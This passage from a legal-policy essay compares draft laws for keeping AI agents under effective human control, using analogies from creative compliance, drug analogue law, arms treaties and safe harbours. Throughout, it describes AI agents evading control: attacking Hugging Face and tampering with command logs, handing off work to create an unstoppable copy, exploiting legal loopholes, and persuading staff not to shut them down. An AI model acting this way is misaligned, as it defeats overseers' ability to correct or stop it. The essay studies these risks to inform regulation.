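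Delay can be profitable even if a company expects to lose. Suppose its agent earns $2 million a month and a regulator says the agent's controls are inadequate. The company disputes this for 18 months, loses and pays a $10 million fine. It earned $36 million during the dispute, so it is $26 million ahead. With a daily penalty of $2 million, the maximum for ordinary violations under the AI Kill Switch Act, the same delay would cost about $1.1 billion if the court counted from the start of the dispute.

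The company may also bargain with the regulator. It knows how often its agent has ignored instructions, while the regulator may know only what the company has reported. The company could offer monthly safety reports, which it already planned to write, if the regulator drops its demand for a central shut-off. A regulator with a small budget and an uncertain case might consider that a decent result.

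*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post that argues for precise precursor bans, gives more weight to this kind of evasion. It warns that companies would meet the formal compliance requirements while building systems ever closer to the forbidden kind, and would treat fines as a business cost. It compares them to multinationals, which it says avoid tax legally and get away with "maybe 80%" of it. That figure is a guess, but the post is right that 80% avoidance would be much worse for a ban on catastrophic AI than for a tax. It also expects company lawyers to find ways around compute caps, so it doesn't claim that every precise rule is safe.

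McBarnet later became more pessimistic about wording of any kind. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) draws on about 25 years of research, including interviews with bankers and their lawyers before the 2008 financial crisis. One interviewee said that if the law was inconvenient to a deal, "the lawyer must get round it". McBarnet notes that one department of a bank could be selling a client a way to take debts off the client's books while another department relied on those books to limit how much the client borrowed. She argues that banks would have looked for a way around the banking rules however regulators had worded them.

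The interviews are good evidence of motive, but they can't show how much different wording would have reduced evasion, because McBarnet was studying people whose job was to get around the law as it stood. Some companies will still try to evade Draft B, but they will have more trouble knowing in advance whether they will succeed.

### Rewriting one's own promises

When a statute requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would, developers write part of the law themselves. They can then rewrite a commitment they find inconvenient.

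In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing the risks of its models. In the old policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

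Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead, which might make the world less safe. This is a serious reason, but competition also tempts companies to skip safeguards, so the pledge no longer applies in the conditions where the public would need it most. The publication Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

No law stopped Anthropic from changing its voluntary policy, and it announced the change openly. The same change would matter more if a statute had made the policy binding, because an enforcer assessing whether the safeguards were adequate would now also have to establish how far ahead of its competitors the company was.

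California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers can still weaken their promises, but they must do so publicly. A stricter law could delay any weakening for 90 days and let a regulator object. But companies would then promise less to begin with, knowing that promises were hard to withdraw.

A framework can also look impressive but change little. Krawiec observes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law, in fields from the environment to health care, reduces or removes an organisation's liability if it can show "effective" internal compliance structures. She finds little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct. A developer might similarly set up a safety committee, train every employee and document it all without making its agent any easier to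 stop.

### Does precise wording encourage aggressive compliance?

The strongest experimental evidence comes from accounting. American rules at the time generally required a company to treat a lease as a purchase, with the debt on its balance sheet, if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A company could keep the debt off its balance sheet by arranging a lease with payments worth 89%.

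In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced financial executives to decide how a company should report a lease. Some applied a precise standard and others a less precise one. The executives with the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment, which made the company's finances look better.

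This supports Draft B, since the executives didn't simply use the vagueness to suit themselves. It also seems to conflict with the lawsuit experiments on self-serving bias that Korobkin describes, possibly because financial executives expect auditors, regulators and perhaps courts to examine their judgements, while people playing plaintiff or defendant in an experiment have little to fear from being wrong.

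If that is the explanation, the result applies to AI developers only where someone competent is likely to check their work. Accountants also have long experience with leases, while developers have far less experience keeping agents under control. Because the executives were classifying a lease that someone else had written, the experiment is better evidence of how people interpret a law than of how they redesign their business to escape it, which is the main worry with Draft A.

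### When the agent finds the way around

As McBarnet describes it, creative compliance needs someone who wants to escape the law and lawyers who can show them how. An AI agent could produce the same result without anyone at the company wanting it.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a booking service running at all hours and never to break Draft A. During a busy weekend, the agent asks a contractor's system to take over some of its work and passes on its notes and instructions. The result is much like a second copy of the agent, which the operator may not know about and can't switch off. The agent has followed both instructions, and the operator never meant to evade anything.

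Some evidence suggests that AI models will look for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave models targets in simulated settings governed by real laws from the past. Lawmakers had since closed many of the loopholes in those laws. The models found about 61% of the known loopholes without being told to look, and also found new ones. When the researchers amended the laws, the models adapted to the new wording. The models may have read about some of the old loopholes during training, so 61% could overstate how many they would find in a new statute. Such prior exposure is less likely to explain how they adapted to the new amendments.

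High cost is one practical limit on evasion, and AI agents could weaken it. The LessWrong post notes that smaller businesses can't afford the corporate structures that multinationals use to avoid tax. If an agent can search a statute for gaps while doing its ordinary work, a small operator could end up with a sophisticated avoidance scheme without paying for it or understanding it.

Intent would then be hard to prove. If Draft A carried criminal penalties only for people who knowingly broke it, the booking company would have two defences. The wording probably doesn't cover the handover, and nobody knew about it. An enforcer might do better under Draft B by arguing that the company should have expected the handover. Researchers have known for years that AI systems can satisfy an instruction while defeating its purpose, so a developer that never tested for this may have taken too little care.

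Precise rules don't guarantee that all agents will behave the same way. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued considerably different numbers and types of tickets. Programmers will probably also disagree about what counts as "a running copy of itself" in a rule for AI agents.

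### Teaching agents standards instead of lists

Nay proposes teaching AI systems legal standards so that they follow the purpose of an instruction. In his example, each instruction given to an AI financial adviser leaves something out. The adviser takes enormous risks when told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. Its designers then change the goal to a high probability of a comfortable amount, and it produces wealth that exists only on paper, because the client can't sell the assets without destroying their value.

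He would add an instruction to act as the client's fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Courts have judged the conduct of many human fiduciaries, and an AI system could learn from those decisions what the duty requires in situations that no list covers.

Nay thinks AI reverses the usual costs of rules and standards, because a system would be expensive to train on a standard but could then apply it cheaply to new situations. People would still have the final say, since courts could judge the system's conduct without understanding how it worked.

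Nay tested whether models understood the duty at all, using thousands of questions based on American court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78% correctly, its predecessor 73%, and a 2020 model 27%, which was worse than guessing. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

A more lasting difficulty is that an agent can understand a standard and still ignore it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Knowing more law could even help an agent find gaps in it. Training would have to make the agent follow the standard, and a high score on legal questions doesn't show that the agent will.

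Evasion also depends on whom the agent serves. Nay gives the extreme example of an adviser that causes a plane crash after betting that the affected shares will fall, and he argues that legal standards, unlike ordinary instructions, are partly designed to protect outsiders. But a fiduciary's main loyalty is to the client, so a loyal agent might help a company that wants to get around Draft A. Developers would need to teach their agents to respect the law's purpose as well as the client's wishes.

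Under either draft, lawmakers could encourage developers to train their agents not to defeat the purpose of the ban. If a developer bound by the list in Draft A had done this, the agent in the booking example might have asked its operator before handing over the work.

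## Can one law combine a list of bans with a general duty?

One law can combine a list of bans with a general duty, as drug laws and arms treaties already do. A combined law could correct most of the mistakes in Draft A and Draft B, but every combination has a drawback, and somebody still has to decide what effective control of an agent means.

### A list with a catch-all clause

The simplest way to combine the two is to add a general phrase to the end of the list. Draft A could end by forbidding "any other act with the same purpose or effect". An operator that paid outsiders to install copies of its agent would then break the law, because the effect is the same as if the agent had copied itself.

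*The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example of a ban without a catch-all phrase. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in Earth orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. The Soviets didn't agree to ban these missiles until 1979. A catch-all covering "any similar use of space" might have stopped the missiles sooner, but it might also have covered ordinary long-range missiles, which pass through space and which neither country wanted to give up.

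Broad wording can also cover things its drafters never imagined. In 1998, Congress banned devices for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works. It had physical "black boxes" in mind, but the ban covered any "technology" or "service" too. Pirates used free software instead of boxes, and courts applied the ban to the programs and to links to websites that offered them, which raised free-speech concerns. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* treats this as a drafting failure, but the wording also partly succeeded, since a ban on boxes alone would have missed the software.

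A catch-all clause can only add to what a law forbids. Adding one to Draft A would cover the outsider's copy, the disabled monitoring program and the secret successor, but the draft would still forbid a company from letting its agent run a routine backup.

Courts may also read the general phrase narrowly, so that it covers only things like those on the list. This principle is called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". One American statute exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers" in interstate or foreign commerce. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that the general phrase covered only transport workers, so an electronics salesman's contract wasn't exempt. The Court used similar reasoning in the 1931 decision about the stolen aeroplane. That statute listed cars, lorries and motorcycles before "any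 other self-propelled vehicle" not designed for rails, and the Court read the whole list as covering only land vehicles.

A court could do the same to Draft A. Its three listed acts are all things the agent does itself, so a judge might read "any other act" as any other act *by the agent*, which would make the outsider's copy legal again. The risk is greater in a criminal case, where courts tend to resolve real doubts in the defendant's favour.

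A drafter can reduce this risk by putting the general words first and then listing the specific acts as examples. The clause might forbid "any arrangement that leaves the people responsible for an agent unable to direct, correct or stop it", then name the three acts and state that they do not limit the general words. Adding "including but not limited to" helps, although some courts have read that phrase narrowly. Stating what the listed acts have in common is probably more reliable, because a judge who is told that the list is about losing control has less reason to look for another connection.

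### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 is a more precise catch-all. American drug law lists controlled drugs in schedules, and a chemist could evade them by slightly altering a molecule. The Act treats an unlisted substance as a schedule I drug, the most restricted kind, if it is similar enough to certain listed drugs and is intended for human consumption.

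The leading case on what a seller must know is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He charged $15 a gram, and the store resold them for $30 to $70. Some labels read "not for human consumption", and others claimed that the product contained none of several controlled drugs or their analogues.

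The government accepted that it had to prove the powders had a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a listed drug, and a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, whether real, claimed or intended. McFadden said he hadn't known that the law controlled his powders. The trial judge didn't tell the jury that this mattered, and the jury convicted McFadden on all nine counts.

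The Supreme Court held that it did matter. A seller is guilty if he knows that federal drug law controls the powder, even if he has no idea what it is. He is also guilty if he knows the features that make it an analogue, even if he has never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had been harmless. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough. He asked readers to guess which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

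JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that the ruling could make it harder to convict people who sell chemically modified drugs. But the ruling protects people who don't know what they are selling.

Suppose a criminal version of Draft A covered anything "substantially similar" to an agent copying itself. Under *McFadden*, an operator would be guilty if she knew that contractors were installing copies whenever her agent asked, even if she had never read the law. She would be innocent if the agent had arranged this without her knowledge. That is fair to her, but the law would miss many of the worst cases. Unlike the drugs in *McFadden*, an agent can act on its own, and one that has escaped control often does things its operator doesn't know about.

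The comparison with chemistry also fails on structure. Chemists can draw two molecules side by side, but that hasn't settled how to judge whether their structures are similar. In its brief supporting McFadden in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity and that scientists had no agreed test. The problem would be worse for software. Two programs can both copy an agent to a new server without sharing a line of code, and changing a single line can disable a shutdown routine. A drafter would have to drop the structural test and ask only whether two programs have similar effects on human control, which is close to Draft B.

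### A general ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts with the general ban. Under the definition published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this test the "general purpose criterion". Under this test, a waterworks can legally use chlorine, but putting the same chlorine in a shell makes it a chemical weapon.

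The treaty also has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. According to OPCW guidance, these identify what countries must declare and what inspectors check, but they do not define chemical weapons. Leaving a chemical off the schedules therefore weakens inspection but doesn't make it legal as a weapon.

The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, fell into such a gap. They were not on the schedules in March 2018, when somebody used one in England to try to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. The general ban still covered the attack. Countries did not update the schedules until November 2019. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected to the proposal and agreed only after other countries accepted its own additions. This was the first update to the schedules, and it took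 effect 180 days later. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that the OPCW found was still not on the schedules.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents CWC Annex Chemicals* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, questions whether the amendment solved the treaty's deeper compliance problems or only masked them. Neither a longer list nor a general ban will stop a government that is willing to break both.

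For agents, the useful idea is to have the list and the general duty serve different purposes. The law could require companies to record replication and allow inspectors to check it, without making replication itself illegal. It could also borrow the treaty's phrase about types and quantities. If an operator allows its agent five copies to handle bookings and the agent makes 5,000, the number alone is reason to suspect that something is wrong.

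The treaty's central test, however, is a bad fit for AI agents. It depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, but an operator can lose control of an agent that was only meant to make bookings. A law for agents would have to test for control instead of purpose. Quantity is also less reliable evidence for agents than for chemicals, because making a tonne of nerve agent takes a factory and a supply of ingredients, while one escaped copy of an AI agent can multiply into a thousand wherever it finds enough computing power.

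### A general duty with safe harbours

A safe harbour turns part of a standard into a rule by listing steps that count as compliance. For example, Draft B could provide that an operator has taken reasonable care if it has a tested shut-off and keeps logs that the agent can't alter. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar device in EU law, the presumption of conformity. A company that follows a technical standard from one of the EU's appointed bodies is presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

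A safe harbour helps most when developers would otherwise be too cautious. In the earlier example, demanding courts led a developer to buy overnight monitoring that wasn't worth its cost. If the $2 million shut-off alone were a safe harbour, the developer would pay for that, expect no damages and skip the monitoring. But with lenient courts, taking no precautions also costs the developer $2 million on average, so the safe harbour only makes the two options equally attractive. A careless company will use a safe harbour only if it expects to lose in court fairly often without one.

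The steps can also go out of date. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was built around digital tape, was partly a safe harbour for people copying music at home. It was obsolete in less than six years.

The worst case is a company that follows the safe harbour's steps while knowing that they no longer work. A legislature can deny such a company protection, but then other companies will worry about what a court might later say they knew. The exception is probably still worthwhile if it requires actual knowledge. An exception for what a company "should have known" would bring back most of the uncertainty that the safe harbour was meant to remove.

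### Presuming that a listed act is unlawful

A law could presume that replication is unlawful unless the developer shows that people remained in control, rather than ban it outright. A harmless backup would then be legal if the developer could show this, and the enforcer would no longer have to reconstruct what happened inside the company. Under the EU AI Act's compute threshold, a provider may similarly argue that its model is an exception.

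A presumption matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose there are 100 known incidents of agents copying themselves. The agents were under control in 90 and out of control in ten, but in half of each group the records are too thin to prove which. If the enforcer must prove loss of control, five dangerous cases go unpunished. If the operator must prove control, all ten are punished, but so are 45 harmless cases.

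That second result gives operators a strong reason to keep records, even though it looks terrible. If thin records became a problem in only a tenth of the controlled cases, the number of harmless operators penalised would fall from 45 to nine. The best argument for putting the burden on operators is that keeping logs costs them much less than reconstructing logs costs an enforcer. Small operators would still suffer most, since they are the most likely to have poor logs and no lawyer.

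Presumptions are also better suited to civil penalties than to crimes. In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a legislature can't easily shift that burden to the defendant.

### Letting an agency write the details

A legislature can also pass a short, broad statute and let an agency write the rules. Drug schedules work partly this way. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in McFadden's case that officials ordinarily update them through a process that includes public notice and comment. In the EU, the European Commission can change "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts.

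This allows rules to change without a new statute. An agency could exempt backups this year and ban a new way of copying agents next year. But it needs the power both to loosen the rules and to tighten them. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise a compute threshold but not lower it, so the government could correct only a threshold that was set too low.

The agency may still be slow, and the companies it regulates will have most of the information and many lobbyists. American courts may also overturn rules that go further than the statute allows. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, although Congress can still expressly let the agency decide. A drafter who wants a regulator to define "running copy" should therefore give it that power in the statute.

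### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* treats this division of labour as the main question. It considers how specific each requirement should be in legislation, in an agency's regulations and in voluntary standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, rather than choosing one form for a whole law. Each level adds detail to the one above. Even in a rule-based system, the legislation is fairly abstract, and the regulations and standards contain the detail. In a principle-based system, the legislation and regulations are both abstract, and the standards may be only slightly more specific.

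Lawmakers would set the maximum level of detail by considering whether they understand the risk, whether they know which behaviour reduces it, how much legal certainty matters and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They would decide who should fill in the detail by comparing each body's expertise, incentives and speed, and checking whether the body above it can supervise it.

Schuett and colleagues apply the framework to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They call the framework a coarse tool and are quite unsure about many of the results.

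| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies linking safeguards to dangerous capabilities | Abstract at every level | Developers, with regulators checking |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Abstract at every level | Developers |
| Reporting information to government | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
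| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for AI flaws | Regulators for ordinary flaws, standards bodies and companies for others |
| Identifying AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, using companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Government for priorities, researchers for methods |
| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for goals, developers for techniques |
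| Controlling training data | Quite abstract | Mostly developers |

Lawmakers would probably split limits on agents the same way. A regulator could already write a precise rule about what a company must report when an agent copies itself without permission. It would have more trouble specifying the safeguards that prevent such copying, because they depend on the system and keep changing.

The proposal therefore begins with broad duties, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and combines them with close supervision. Regulators would need information and the power to correct bad practices. Before deploying a system, developers might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent experts would test models and check companies' claims. The proposal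 would apply only to developers of the most advanced systems. Schuett and colleagues think those companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty, and they want lighter regulation for everyone else.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" expects regulation to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. It would favor rules sooner if adequate safety measures already existed and lawmakers could describe them, if people outside the big companies could develop such measures equally well, or if legal certainty became a key goal. In 2024 it judged that, overall, these conditions didn't hold.

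Regulation can also move from detailed rules towards principles. American nuclear regulators began making this change in the 1990s because their rules were burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. These regulators had started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

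The proposal doesn't set a date or a test for the change, so a company that likes vague duties can always argue that best practice is still immature. The company safety policies it relies on have also proved less firm than they looked in 2024. Schuett and colleagues describe a commitment to pause as a typical part of such policies, and Anthropic has since weakened its own commitment.

### Can an inexpert regulator supervise principles?

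The main objection is that this approach needs a skilled regulator when regulators have the least skill. If officials can't tell whether a safety case is sound, a broad duty under "close oversight" means the company decides for itself and an official approves the decision. A crude rule might do better, because even an inexperienced inspector can check whether a shut-off works within a minute.

Schuett and colleagues concede that regulators have limited expertise, but answer that judging a company's practices is much easier than writing detailed rules for them, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. This is partly convincing, since someone who couldn't design a bridge might still notice that the engineer never tested it. But even experts found the Hugging Face breach difficult to reconstruct, and OpenAI's own responders misjudged the alert of 27 June. An official who knew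 less than those responders would probably have accepted their advice.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests building the expertise through registration. A developer would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large its most advanced models are, what data it used, how it tested them and what it knows about their abilities and risks. It wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register. Officials would see information from every developer and could learn which questions to ask.

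Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt the use of a dangerous product by suspending its registration. This would not have stopped most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, because they ran on an internal model that had no buyers. Hadfield leaves open whether the checks should extend to purely internal use.

Registration costs less than a licensing system and seems worth having before principles take effect. But it takes time, so a legislature worried about the next two years may prefer a few crude rules immediately. One law could combine simple rules for the things an inexperienced regulator can check with a general duty for the rest.

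### Draft C

The following clause tries to do that. Like the other drafts, it is only an illustration, and it carries civil penalties.

> **1. Duty.** Developers and operators must take reasonable care to prevent an agent from operating outside effective human control.
>
> **2. Presumptions.** A court must presume a breach of clause 1 if an agent does any of the following, or gets someone else to do it: (a) creates a running copy of itself; (b) changes its own weights, code, objectives or safeguards, or trains another model; (c) obtains money or computing power for its own operation. A defendant rebuts the presumption by showing that the people responsible kept effective control, or that the defendant took reasonable care. This list does not limit clause 1.
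>
> **3. Safe harbour.** A developer or operator complies with clause 1 if it: (a) lists the machines and accounts that the agent may use and can cut off each one; (b) tests every month that it can halt all known copies within one minute; (c) keeps logs that the agent cannot alter; and (d) stops the agent and investigates if there is any sign that it has evaded these measures. This clause does not apply to anyone who knows that the measures are inadequate, or to any agent that has evaded them in a test.
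>
> **4. Review.** The regulator must review clauses 2 and 3 every two years and may amend them. Clause 3 expires if a review is more than six months late.

Only the safe harbour expires, because if the rest of the law expired too, companies that disliked it would benefit from delaying the review. However, companies could lose their protection because the regulator was slow. A defendant can also win by proving reasonable care, since clause 2 would otherwise amount to strict liability.

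The table applies Draft C to cases that Draft A or Draft B decided badly.

| Case | Earlier problem | Result under Draft C |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts a second instance of an agent | Draft A was unclear | Legal if the operator can halt both |
| An agent runs a backup on its owner's server | Draft A banned it | Legal if the owner shows control |
| An agent runs an approved fine-tuning job on itself | Draft A banned it | Legal, since the approval and planned tests help show control |
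| An agent pays for hosting from its profits or a fixed budget | Draft A banned both | Legal if the owner can freeze the account |
| An outsider installs a copy at the agent's request | Draft A allowed it | Presumption of breach |
| An agent switches off a separate monitoring program | Draft A allowed it | Presumption of breach |
| An agent secretly trains a successor | Draft A allowed it | Presumption of breach |
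| An agent edits its memory file | Draft A ignored even dangerous edits | Presumption only if the edit changes its objectives or safeguards |
| Two companies' agents pay each other's hosting bills | Draft A allowed it | Presumption of breach |
| A company has a shut-off and logs but no overnight staff | Draft B gave no clear answer | Legal if the company meets clause 3 |
| A laboratory has run every known test on an agent that once evaded its controls | Draft B gave no clear answer | Still no clear answer |

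Draft C would also have changed the case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The agents tampered with the record of their commands, which looks like a change to a safeguard, so OpenAI would have had to prove control or reasonable care. But this presumption is useful only once somebody outside the company knows about the tampering. Draft C gives nobody a right to inspect a laboratory, so an enforcer would still have acted only after the attack.

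Some harmless conduct would still break the law. An owner who controlled a backup but lost the logs might be unable to prove that control. The one-minute limit is also too short for some systems, such as the grid-balancing agent that needs ten minutes to hand over safely. Its operator would have to give up the safe harbour or build a shut-off that could cause a blackout. The regulator could set a different limit for grids, but only after noticing the problem.

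People would still argue about memory files. If an agent writes itself a note to finish urgent jobs before answering messages, a court could call that ordinary planning or a change of objectives. The decision might depend on whether one of the unanswered messages was an order to stop.

The most worrying failures involve none of the three listed powers. Suppose an operator has followed every step in clause 3, and its agent persuades the only employee on duty that shutting it down would endanger a patient. The shut-off works, the logs are intact and there is only one copy of the agent. If the operator didn't know its agent could do this, the operator has complied with Draft C, even though the agent acted to keep itself running.
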